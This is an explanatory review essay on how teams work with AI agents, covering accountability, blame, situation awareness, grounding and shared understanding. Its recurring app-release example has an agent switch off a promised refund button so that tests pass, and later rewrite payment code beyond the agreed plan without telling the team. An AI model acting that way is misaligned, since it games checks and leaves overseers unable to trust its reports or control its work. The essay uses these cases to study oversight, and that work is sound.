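Some summaries of the study leave out the subgroup. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues open a Harvard Business Review article by saying in general terms that humanising AI can reduce the quality of review. BCG's summary of that article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18% fewer errors when AI was "framed as an employee". It mentions neither the subgroup nor the lack of an average effect. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure. The comparison behind it probably involved about 110 people, not the 1,200 a reader would naturally assume.

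The percentages differ for less important reasons. The March paper's 16% is the fall in F1, from 0.44 to about 0.37. Recall, which is closer to what most people mean by "errors found", fell 19%, from 0.37 to about 0.30. BCG doesn't explain its 18%, and Heil's 17% comes from the later version. All these figures describe a drop of about seven points in the same small group.

The article's opening also presents damage to "professional identity and trust" as a finding of the randomised experiment. In the March paper, the link between how leaders present AI and managers' identity and trust is only a survey correlation. The experiment found no effect on managers' wish to adopt AI or on their worries about job security. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research initiative, is more careful and reports both the insignificant average and the subgroup result.

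### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues attribute their result to an "accountability wedge", a gap between where people feel responsibility lies and where anyone can enforce it. An agent has no job or reputation to lose, which is also why some critics prefer to call it a tool. If a manager feels that the agent is responsible for an error, some of the responsibility shifts from people, whom the company can hold to account, to something it can't.

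The paper illustrates this possibility with an invented agent called Heath Ledger, which reads invoices, matches them to orders and drafts approvals in a finance department. A manager must sign before any money leaves the company. A manager who regards Heath Ledger as software would probably treat its draft as their own work. One who regards it as the colleague in charge of invoices might feel that a wrong amount is Heath Ledger's mistake and so read the draft less closely, even though the signature has the same legal force in both cases.

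Interviews suggest that some managers do think this way. One told the researchers that if an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports that people at another manager's company ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. Matthew Kropp, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune (2026) that people must not "transfer the responsibility mentally" to what is "just a piece of software".

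Delegation alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Among managers with agents on the chart, those who thought a human had drafted the documents scored about five points higher than the AI tool group and asked for another reviewer less often. These estimates are as rough as the others, but they run opposite to the AI employee results. In The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles suggests that people who manage humans check closely because they tend to assume that a subordinate's mistake "is on me". She also told HCAMag that managers assume their company wouldn't have given them a bad AI employee.

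The explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it directly. Managers divided responsibility after they finished reviewing, so those who had checked carelessly or decided to ask for another reviewer may have felt less responsible as a result. To show that the feeling comes first, researchers would have to change how responsible managers feel before the review and see whether they check differently.

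### When people blame the human instead

Another set of experiments seems to show the opposite. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), people put more of the blame on a human whose partner was an AI than on one whose partner was another human. Across four experiments, 1,801 people recruited online read about a pair of workers who process loan applications at a lender. An internal investigation finds that the pair made an error, but nothing indicates which of them caused it. The error is serious in most versions and clerical in one. Participants then divided responsibility between the partners on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 puts all of it on the human the study was about.

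In some versions, participants imagined being that human, and in others they judged someone else. The last column of the table gives the effect size, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Participants | Who is judged | Error | Human's share with AI partner | Human's share with human partner | Effect size |
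|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 (both versions) | Another person | Falsified client finances | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | | Another person | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 601 (both versions) | Another person | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
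| 4 | | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The difference went in the same direction every time and ranged from 7 to 13 points. In the first study, though, participants with an AI partner still assigned themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility, so people don't always blame the human more than the AI. People also disagreed more when an AI was involved. In the falsified finances case, answers were about twice as spread out for mixed pairs as for human pairs, where most people chose a nearly even split.

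Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame the human because they regard an AI as less free to choose. People usually put less blame on an employee who only follows orders, and participants may see an AI the same way. In the second study, participants rated the human as more autonomous than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so they can't be sure that it caused the blame. They found no support for two other explanations, that AI threatens people's self-worth or that people blame the human because an AI seems to lack a mind.

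All the participants were imagining an error, and accepting blame in an online survey has no consequences. The four studies used a single setting, and the researchers did not register them in advance. The results all pointed in the same direction, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but people might behave differently with a job or a bonus at stake.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the comparisons were different. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner. In their main result, Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with an AI tool. Someone could accept more blame when working with an AI than with a human colleague, and still accept less blame if the company calls the AI an employee rather than a tool.

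Wiles and colleagues' data can also be used for the closer comparison, between ALEX-3 and the human Alex. At companies without agents on the chart, managers assigned themselves about 4 points more responsibility when ALEX-3 had done the drafting than when Alex had. Nyilasy and colleagues would predict an increase, though this one is small enough to be chance. At companies with agents on the chart, managers assigned themselves about 6 points less, the opposite of what Nyilasy and colleagues found, though that figure is also uncertain.

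If the reversal is real, perceived autonomy could explain both findings. People may excuse an AI that seems only to follow instructions, but listing it on the org chart may make it seem freer to make its own decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether their effect reverses when an AI has broad delegated authority. An experiment that varied only the AI's authority would help settle this.

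The people in the two sets of experiments also had different roles. Nyilasy and colleagues described co-workers who had made a decision together, and nobody could tell who had gone wrong. Wiles and colleagues' participants reviewed documents and believed they knew who had drafted them. A reviewer is at fault only for missing an error, and can point to whoever made it. The answers participants could choose from may also matter. Managers could assign responsibility to their team or their leaders, whereas the people judging the loan errors had to divide all of it between the human and the other partner.

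Two other obvious differences explain little. An AI partner raised the human's share by similar amounts whether participants were judging themselves or someone else, although they assigned themselves about 9 points less than they assigned to someone else. Whether the error is a moral wrong also seems to matter little. A clerical mistake with file numbers, which is closer to the errors in the managers' documents, produced nearly as large an effect as falsified finances.

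Timing may matter more. The managers assigned responsibility for documents they had just reviewed, before anything had gone wrong, while Nyilasy and colleagues asked about errors that had already done harm. Together, the findings may mean that a manager feels less responsible for an agent's work while checking it, but gets more of the blame from others once it fails. No experiment has followed the same error through both stages. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers themselves said it was unclear who should answer for failures as companies give AI more autonomy.

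### Judgments that nobody can defend

Wiles and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance who will answer for an agent's errors. But a person can be formally responsible for a decision and still be unable to explain it. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a position paper for a CSCW workshop, calls this an unowned judgment, meaning an evaluation or decision that an AI has helped to shape and that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind.

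Ye's first example is peer review. One reviewer forms her own view of a paper and uses a language model to polish the wording. Another submits objections that a model produced without being able to say why they are right, so he has signed a judgment he can't defend. A reviewer may legitimately adopt a model's criticism if he has examined it, agrees with it and can argue for it himself.

Rules against AI use tend to miss this distinction. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, banned language models from one of its two reviewing tracks in 2026. It used hidden prompts to detect violations and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Ye argues that such detection can establish that a model took part, but not whether the reviewer understood the result. A complete record of who wrote each sentence has the same weakness, because a person can type every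 word of an argument that came from a machine.

The problem could easily arise in a team with an agent. Suppose an agent recommends cutting a supplier, a junior analyst tidies up the text and a director signs it. The analyst and the director can each say truthfully what they did. But if the supplier asks why it was cut, the director may have only the agent's paragraph to offer. Blaming the director would satisfy the rules, but it might make her what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

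Ye argues from examples and doesn't measure how often this happens. People signed reports they hadn't understood long before language models existed. AI may make the problem more common because it can produce a plausible reason for almost anything in seconds, so a reviewer short of time has less need to work out their own.

### Who gets the credit

Credit can go wrong in the opposite way, when someone fully understands the work and takes responsibility for it but loses colleagues' respect for having used AI. Ye's example comes from an interview study of Chinese newsrooms, where journalists widely used AI to draft, summarise and translate but often kept quiet about it because they feared colleagues would consider them lazy or careless editors. When everyone hides their AI use, a team can't agree on which uses are acceptable, and nobody else knows which parts of a story an AI has shaped.

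An agent in a shared channel makes such secrecy harder, since colleagues can see who asked it for what. That could make AI use seem normal or drive people who worry about their reputation back to private chatbots. Ye expects concealment to continue as long as people get less credit when they admit using AI, and warns that detailed records may also be used for surveillance.

Companies could instead reward people for working with agents. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a registered trial at a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of them will receive recognition, visibility and chances of promotion for the agents they create.

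## How does a team keep track of what an agent is doing?

A team keeps track of an agent mostly through the agent's reports, because people can't watch it work the way they watch each other. Anyone responsible for its mistakes therefore depends on it to report the right information in time for them to act. Researchers in human-autonomy teaming treat this as situation awareness, a concept they have used for decades to study pilots and military operators.

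Mica Endsley, whose definition the National Academies committee uses, divides situation awareness into three levels. The afternoon before a company releases a new version of its shopping app, an agent might post in the chat that it has switched off the new refund button and that all tests now pass.

- Level 1, perception: the release manager sees the message.
- Level 2, comprehension: she understands that the new version lacks a feature the company has promised.
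- Level 3, projection: she anticipates that customers will look for the button tomorrow and complain.

A manager who reads "all tests pass" and checks nothing further has reached only the first level of situation awareness. In a 2021 review, Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

### Who needs to know what

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. A team falls short if the person who needs a piece of information doesn't have it, even if a teammate does. Shared situation awareness covers only what several members need in common.

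Suppose three people and the agent are working on the release. Maya decides whether it goes ahead, Tom wrote the payment code, and Ana writes to customers. The agent tests the code, fixes small faults and assembles the new version.

| Member | What they must know | What goes wrong if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | The refund button is off | She approves a version without a promised feature |
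| Tom | The agent switched the button off and did not repair the code behind it | He assumes the fault is gone and builds on it |
| Ana | Customers won't have the button tomorrow | She announces something they can't find |
| The agent | Ana's announcement goes out at 9 a.m. and mentions refunds | It handles the button as an optional extra |

All four need to know the release time and the final list of features, so these belong to shared awareness. Only Tom and the agent need to know which test failed.

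Now suppose the agent reports the change only in the engineers' channel. Tom reads the message and understands it. Ana doesn't follow that channel, so at 9 a.m. she tells customers about a button that isn't there. The team's awareness failed because Ana lacked the information, even though Tom had it.

The committee recommends displays that fit each role and let people switch on a view of what matters to the others. If everyone received everything, Ana would have to find one important message among dozens of test reports. The agent also needs information about people, as the table's last row shows. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* calls this "bi-directional transparency".

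### What colleagues pick up without asking

Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) came to a similar problem by watching people share a room or a document. They use the term "workspace awareness" to mean knowing who is in a shared workspace, what they are doing and what they have changed. The computer scientists Carl Gutwin and Saul Greenberg developed the idea for software that lets several people edit the same thing at once.

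People get most of this awareness from each other with very little effort. Someone who reaches for a folder shows everyone at the table, without meaning to, that they are about to use it. In a well-known study of a London Underground control room, Christian Heath and Paul Luff described staff who listened in on each other's calls while doing their own work. The person in charge of passenger announcements could overhear the controller dealing with a delay and start preparing an announcement before anyone asked. Shared documents provide some of this awareness through coloured cursors and edit histories.

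An agent working in the background gives fewer signs of what it is doing than a person does. A cursor is useful for following a person, who works in one place at a time, but an agent may change forty files before a colleague has opened the first. An agent that is stuck may also look just like one that is making progress, without the visible frustration of a person who has frowned at a screen for an hour. Users of Google's Team Agent had a similar problem when they couldn't tell what the agent had remembered.

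The same agent can also report far too much. It can log every step and notify everyone involved, and people who receive fifty notifications a day soon stop reading them. Colleagues rarely cause this problem because writing a message takes some effort, so they tend to write only when they think it matters. Sending a message takes an agent almost no effort, so its designers or the team have to decide what it should report.

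### A drone crew with a software pilot

The best-known experiments on how an agent shares information put a software pilot into a simulated drone crew. Nancy Cooke of Arizona State University and her colleagues ran them in a laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which built the software pilot. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the work in full.

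A three-member crew communicates by text chat and has 40 minutes to photograph as many targets as possible. For each target, the members have to exchange information in a fixed order. The navigator tells the pilot about the target and any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot and photographer then agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera. Finally, the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good, so they can move on.

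Before the software pilot was ready, the researchers tested what people expect of one. They ran 20 three-person crews, each with a human pilot who sat out of sight, and told the other two members of half the crews that the pilot was synthetic. The two sets of crews performed equally well. People who were told the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly as a team member and were keener to work with it again. They also made more suggestions (696 in total, against 511), which the researchers interpreted as a wish to control the machine, but the average difference could easily have been due to chance. When asked afterwards whether they had ever suspected that the pilot was human, 90% of this group said yes. The question itself may have prompted the suspicion, but the answers still make the study weak evidence about attitudes to machines.

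The main experiment used the real software. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it ran on ACT-R, a system psychologists use to simulate human memory, attention and decision-making. The pilot was not a language model and often failed to understand ordinary chat, so the researchers gave participants a template for writing to it. They compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind. The 70 participants were mostly male students. One kind of crew had the software pilot and another had a novice human pilot. In the third, a researcher played an expert pilot, following a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time. Each crew flew five missions.

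| Average result | Software pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

Crews with the software pilot had a higher overall mission score than crews of novices, but the difference could be due to chance. With ten crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. The crews with the software pilot were less efficient at the targets, where members had to exchange information quickly. Crews with an expert did better than both other groups on every measure in the table. They also improved over the first four missions, while the crews with the software pilot scored lower in the fifth mission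 than in the first.

The researchers also disrupted the missions with "roadblocks", such as a target that appeared without warning, and measured team situation awareness by how the crews responded. Crews with an expert had about four times the odds of overcoming a roadblock that crews of novices had, and about seven times the odds that crews with the software pilot had. Crews of novices and crews with the software pilot did not differ reliably.

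The software pilot could fly well enough. In 120 test runs with simple programs in place of its human partners, it scored 889, more than the novice human pilots averaged. With people, its score fell to 608. Technical faults left the pilot unresponsive in four missions, which may explain some of the fall. Its scores also varied three times as much as the novices', so a few very poor flights may have pulled down the average. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, the journal version of the study, that software could become a full teammate but that its teamwork had to improve first.

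### Pushing and pulling information

Cooke's group traced the crews' difficulties to how members shared information. Members push information when they offer it before anyone asks, and pull it when they ask for it. For example, a navigator pushes by sending the altitude limit for the next target while the pilot is still busy with the last one. A pilot who has to ask for the limit is pulling.

Members of good teams mostly push information, sharing it before anyone asks. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues note that high-performing human teams ask fewer questions yet still get the information they need. The 20 crews with hidden human pilots moved in this direction over five missions. Members told each other more about their own status, and their questions about each other's status fell from 12.5 to 8.3 per mission, though that drop could be due to chance.

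The software pilot could identify what it needed to fly the aircraft, but it did not anticipate what its teammates needed. According to the National Academies committee, the human members had to ask for the missing information, which delayed the photographs. They then adapted to the pilot's habits, and coordination broke down across the crew. An agent that communicates poorly may therefore do more damage than its own missing messages cause, because it can change how its teammates behave.

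Cooke and colleagues summarise the crews with the software pilot as pulling more than they pushed, but their counts are better evidence of too little pushing than of a lot of pulling. These crews made an average of 14.9 status updates, against 19.3 with a novice and 25.5 with an expert, and had to repeat requests more often. Their questions about each other's status did not decline with practice, as the other crews' did, but they asked fewer in the first mission (5.5, against 14.2 in the crews of novices) and still asked fewer in the last. A crew that neither offers information nor asks for it may be in the worst position.

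Results from the crews with an expert suggest that one member who sends and requests information at the right moments can improve a whole team. The committee concluded from this research that an agent might subtly coach a team's coordination. But the coach in this experiment was a human who followed a script and also flew better than the novices, so communication may not explain the whole advantage.

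A language model can understand an ordinary chat message without a template, and a proactive agent sends information all day, so the software pilot's weakness may matter less now. Two smaller results from the same laboratory may still apply. In an earlier experiment that compared voice with text chat, crews using chat took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message, and shorter delays went with higher scores. In an office the delay may be hours, and a warning can't help until someone opens it. In the experiment with hidden human pilots, the researchers sometimes cut the chat link between two members, and the crews usually didn't notice, because silence is normal in a chat. For the same reason, a team can easily overlook an agent that has stopped working.

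### Is awareness in people's heads or between them?

Cooke and her colleagues used the software pilot to test interactive team cognition, a theory they had drawn from the laboratory's earlier experiments with human crews. As *Team Cognition as Interaction* (2015) explains, the theory holds that a team's thinking takes place in the interactions between members, so researchers should measure it there rather than by adding up what each member knows.

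One of their measures uses the times at which a crew completes the three steps for a target. *I* is the time when the navigator gives the information, *N* when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and *F* when the photographer gives feedback about a good picture. The coordination score is

κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

If the information arrives at minute 2, the negotiation at minute 5 and the feedback at minute 6, κ is 4 divided by 1, or 4. If the crew instead negotiates at minute 2 and gets the information at minute 5, with feedback still at minute 6, κ is 1 divided by 4, or 0.25. A score below 1 means the crew negotiated before it had the information. The score describes the crew as a whole, and no single member's knowledge or skill could produce it.

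The main experiment fits the theory, since a pilot with good knowledge of its own job still left its crew inefficient. But it doesn't rule out the older view that shared knowledge is what matters, because the crews may also have differed in what their members knew. Cooke and colleagues tested the crews' knowledge but didn't include the results in the report.

For the app release, a researcher following Endsley would stop Ana at 8:45 and ask her which features customers will have. A researcher following Cooke would check whether the agent had messaged Ana about the button and whether she had changed her announcement as a result. Asking Ana would reveal that she had read the message but misunderstood it. Examining the messages doesn't interrupt anyone, and a team whose agent works in its chat already has the records.

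### Seeing, predicting and steering

Awareness is of little use to people who can't act on it. Coactive Design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, is a method for designing machines around the ways in which they and people depend on each other. The designer goes through a job step by step and asks who could do each step, who could help, and what they would need from one another. The answers lead to three kinds of requirement:

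- Observability: others can see the relevant parts of what the agent is doing and what state it is in.
- Predictability: others can anticipate its actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability: others can change what it does, and it can also influence what they do.

In the app release, the agent is observable if it posts every change to the feature list where Ana can see it. A rule that it never removes a feature after noon would make it more predictable. It is directable if Maya can stop it and restore the button. Observability and predictability correspond roughly to Endsley's levels of perception and projection, but directability has no counterpart among those levels. A team could see exactly what its agent was about to do and still be unable to prevent it, which is why Qadri and colleagues want agents' actions to be easy to reverse.

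Much of the work on observability concerns displays that show people what an AI system is doing. The National Academies committee distinguishes these real-time displays from explanations, which people mostly read afterwards. It describes a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended plans. Each participant used three versions of the display: one with only basic information about the agent's plan, one that added the agent's reasoning, and one that also showed how uncertain the agent was.

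Adding the agent's reasoning raised people's rate of correctly accepting its advice by 11% and of correctly rejecting it by 12%. Adding its uncertainty raised correct rejections by a further 14% but correct acceptances by only 2%, so knowing how unsure the agent was mainly helped people catch its mistakes. A later review of 15 studies by Wickens and colleagues found that transparency helps people who have lost track of an automated system.

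The additional information did not make participants in Mercado's experiment feel more overloaded, and several other experiments had similar results. In at least one, however, displaying uncertainty did increase workload, and in others too much information could do harm, depending partly on the user's personality. These experiments concern an operator whose job is to supervise the system. In an office, an agent's updates take up the time of everyone who reads them. If twelve people each spend half a minute on each of twenty updates a day, the team spends two hours a day keeping track of its agent. The committee found that little research had explored how group dynamics and shared responsibility affect transparency.

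It also warned that explanations can make people trust a system more even when they add no meaningful information. Asking a team whether it feels well informed is therefore a poor test of a display. It is much better to measure, as Mercado did, whether people reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice.

### When the plan changes after everyone has agreed

The software pilot followed the same rules on every mission, but an agent built on a language model may revise its plan several times in an afternoon. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that this challenges the theory of team situation awareness, which assumes that teammates who have reached a shared understanding can keep it by correcting small differences as they go. They doubt that this works with an open-ended agent, meaning one that can change its actions, its account of the task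 and even its priorities in ways nobody can fully specify beforehand.

Suppose that at 10 a.m. Maya's team agrees that the agent will repair three faults and have the release ready by 4 p.m. At 11:30 the agent finds that the second repair breaks something else, so it replaces a whole component, which leads it to rewrite part of the payment code. At 2 p.m. everyone would still agree on the goal and the deadline, but the people are expecting three small repairs and don't know about the new component or the changes to the payment code.

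This team has lost what Lou and colleagues call projection congruence, the degree to which people and an agent expect similar futures and give similar weight to competing goals, such as finishing on time and keeping every feature. They think repeated interaction may sometimes reduce it. An agent may revise its plan faster than people can follow, and each step may look reasonable given the one before, so nobody sees a moment to object. A possible result is what they call "oversight decoupling", in which people agree with the agent about the state of the work but no longer control how it makes decisions.

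An agent can also change between tasks. The company behind it may update the model, or the agent may gain new tools or memories, so that what a team learned about it last month no longer holds. This may be a more serious problem than a change of plan during a task, because a team can ask an agent to announce a new plan, but the agent may have no way of knowing that an update has changed how it handles certain requests.

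The same researchers were more optimistic a year earlier. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) based their account in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* on team situation awareness and expected continuous feedback to keep that awareness up to date. Neither paper reports an experiment, so their change of view rests on argument rather than new data.

The argument also overstates how static the older theory is. Endsley's third level is about the future, and the National Academies committee had already written that a team's awareness must follow changing goals, plans and assignments. Human colleagues change their plans too. Lou and colleagues reply that shared norms and accountability restrain people, which is plausible but debatable. Their criticism seems to apply less to interactive team cognition, which treats awareness as an ongoing activity rather than a state. Lou and colleagues also limit their analysis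 to one person and one agent. With three people, a change of plan might reach one person but not another, so the humans would begin to disagree with each other as well as with the agent.

An experiment could test this argument. Lou and colleagues call for measures of projection congruence and for studies that follow it over time. Researchers could give teams of three an agent and a task lasting several days, and let the agent revise its plan in only half of the teams. Every few hours, they would ask each person what the agent will do next, what it will have finished by the evening and which goal it will drop if time runs short. They would score these predictions against what the agent then does, because its own description of its plans may be wrong. A third set of teams, with a human colleague who changes plans equally often, would show whether the problem is specific to agents.

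If Lou and colleagues are right, agreement on the first morning should predict success for teams whose agent keeps to its plan, but not for teams whose agent changes it. In the second group, people's predictions should get worse over the days while their confidence stays high. The researchers could have some of the agents announce each change of plan in a sentence or two. If that made people's predictions accurate again, the older theory would still hold, and teams would only need more frequent updates.

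## How do people and agents reach a shared understanding of the work?

People reach a shared understanding mostly by checking, as they talk, that others have understood what they meant. Language models have tended to do little of this, although newer agents ask more questions. Teams also write down goals and plans for their agents, but an agent may keep following the written version after the team has changed its mind. Situation awareness isn't enough for a shared understanding, because people can watch every step of a job and still disagree about what the job is.

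### Evidence of understanding

In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people in a conversation build common ground, the knowledge they share and know they share. They called this process grounding. As Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) summarise the theory in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, a statement becomes part of the common ground only when there is evidence that the listener has understood it, such as an acknowledgement or a reply that makes sense.

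Suppose Ana and Maya, from the team releasing a shopping app, share a chat with an agent.

- Presentation: Ana asks the agent to send the new version to the testers before the weekend.
- Clarification: The agent asks whether she means the six testers on the staff or the 400 customers who volunteered to try it.
- Repair: Ana says she means the customers. Maya adds that nothing can go out until she has approved the prices.
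- Acceptance: The agent replies that it will send the new version to the 400 customers on Friday, once Maya has approved the prices. Ana and Maya both confirm.

If the agent had answered the request with only "Will do!" and sent the new version to six colleagues on Thursday, Ana would have spent the weekend waiting for comments from customers who never received it. Maya would have seen the reply and assumed that the agent was waiting for her approval. "Will do!" sounds like acceptance, but it fits both meanings of "testers", so it is no evidence that the agent picked the right one. The longer reply was better evidence because it included the details they could have disagreed about. Maya also saw it, and she would have learned nothing if Ana and the agent had settled the matter in private.

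People look for just enough understanding for their current purpose, so a request to fix a typo needs less confirmation than a message to 400 customers. They also try to keep their combined effort low, and it is often easier to send a rough message and answer a question about it than to write a perfect one. Reaching an understanding also saves effort later. In experiments from the 1960s, pairs who had to describe unfamiliar shapes to each other needed fewer and fewer words as they settled on names for them.

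### Do language models check?

Early models did little to check for shared understanding. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), a study led by Omar Shaikh, compared GPT-3.5's turns in a conversation with turns written by people. The model produced 64% fewer follow-up questions and 83% fewer acknowledgements than people did. In two of the three sets of conversations, it never asked for clarification.

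Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, examined logs of real conversations with chatbots. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and chatbots in 2%. The paper summarises this as models being three times less likely to clarify than humans, but the humans in that comparison were users. In another set of conversations, people playing the assistant also clarified in only about 2% of their turns. Follow-up questions are more convincing evidence of a difference between chatbots and human assistants, because users asked almost 16 times as many as chatbots did but only 1.7 times as many as human assistants did. Users also corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3% with human assistants, though the tasks differed.

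The same researchers built a test from 1,740 real requests, only some of which called for the model to ask a question. Models from 2024 and early 2025 responded appropriately 23% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was. A small model improved to 54% with the help of a separate program that predicted when a question was needed and prompted the model to ask. Evidently the model could ask questions but rarely did so unprompted.

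Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

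An agent also has to remember the answers people give it. Poelitz and her co-authors had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older model. One partner could see a target pattern and had to explain it to the other, who chose four pieces from 24, many of which looked alike. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions could see the other's board, and these pairs solved more puzzles. Human pairs who can't see each other's work usually make up for it by talking more. When the board was hidden, the pairs with GPT-4.1 instead asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer corrections. One person asked whether a piece was right, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another told the model to rotate a piece and had to repeat the instruction in the next puzzle. The pairs' accuracy did not improve with practice.

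Language-model agents still have this problem. *PARLEY* (2026) classified the failures of agents that worked on puzzles together, each with part of the information. Vague, wordy or repetitive messages that failed to establish a shared understanding accounted for 17.4% of the failures. One agent submitted "pink flip-flop" as an answer, learned that it was wrong and submitted it again.

Asking questions can also have a drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people consult a chatbot about everyday decisions, such as buying a door lock. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. The recommendations were paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, and two out of three broke one of the person's stated requirements, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the person needed it within one.

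People who had answered the chatbot's questions felt that it understood them better. They spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error was in a part that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations than the other group, so they were less critical in general. An agent's questions are good evidence that it is trying to understand a request, but people may also take them as evidence that the result is right.

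### Compatible knowledge, not identical knowledge

Grounding establishes a shared understanding of one statement at a time. A team that works together for weeks also needs a shared mental model, meaning compatible understandings of the task, the tools and each other. Researchers often divide this model into two parts, according to the Microsoft Research paper *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026). The task model covers goals, procedures and constraints, and the team model covers who does what, who knows what and how people work together. Studies have repeatedly linked this shared understanding to better coordination and performance.

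Team members' knowledge has to fit together, but it doesn't have to be the same. Tom, who wrote the app's payment code, needn't know how to write to customers, and Ana needn't know how the code works. But if Tom thinks "refunds are ready" means that the code passes its tests, while Ana thinks it means that customers can get their money back, her announcement will be wrong even though Tom told her the truth. Identical beliefs can also fail to fit together. If Tom, Ana and Maya each believe that one of the others is checking the agent's work, nobody will check it.

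Adding an agent extends both models. People need to know what the agent does well and who needs to review its work, and the agent needs some record of who is responsible for what. Lindley and colleagues note that efforts to make AI explainable often help people understand the AI without giving the AI information about the people. They use "understanding" to mean the records an agent keeps and the actions it takes, and don't claim that it understands as a person does. The practical test is therefore whether the agent's actions fit with everyone else's.

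### When the agent models its partner

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a video game to test whether an agent that understands its partner better is a better teammate. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what someone else believes, wants or intends, and it is mutual when each partner makes these inferences about the other.

Each participant ran a virtual kitchen with one agent based on GPT-4o mini. They made burgers in timed games, in a narrow space where they could see and block each other. In one version, the agent regularly reviewed the game so far, wrote a short description of the person's habits and adjusted its plans to them. The other version did not do this. Everyone played three games with each version, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers assigned people to four groups, which differed in who could send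 messages. They recruited 80 people at a university and analysed data from the 68 who had played actively and had complete data.

The table shows the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | People | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Human only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 |
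| Nobody | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 |

With human partners, giving the agent theory of mind made no significant difference to the scores. People felt that the agent with this ability understood them better, but the effect was fairly small (0.34 standard deviations). In an earlier trial with a simple, predictable program in place of the human, theory of mind had raised the average score from 115.5 to 136.

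Pairs in which both partners could send messages scored lowest. Most people who could write to the agent sent fewer than one message per game on average, and many said that messages distracted them. They judged the agent by its movements and felt it understood them when it did something useful that they weren't already doing. This makes sense in a game where players can always see their partner and have to reach for the mouse to send a message while steering with the keyboard. The result is weak evidence against messages in an office, where an agent may work out of sight for hours and a question takes only a minute. The groups were also small, but the experiment does show that feeling understood is a poor predictor of how well a pair works together.

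### Articulation work

People have to keep their understandings compatible by continually fitting their separate tasks together, which CSCW researchers call articulation work. For example, Tom warns Ana that the refund button will be late, she moves her announcement, and Maya works out who should tell the call centre. None of this appears on anyone's task list, but the release would fail without it. Even a team with a detailed plan needs this work, because people still have to decide what the plan means when something unexpected happens.

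An agent can take over some tasks but add to the work of maintaining a shared understanding. Colleagues learn that a plan has changed by attending the meeting or hearing about it over lunch. An agent has only the information it gets through messages, files and its other tools, so somebody has to tell it about the change. Many teams try to avoid this extra work by writing down what an agent needs.

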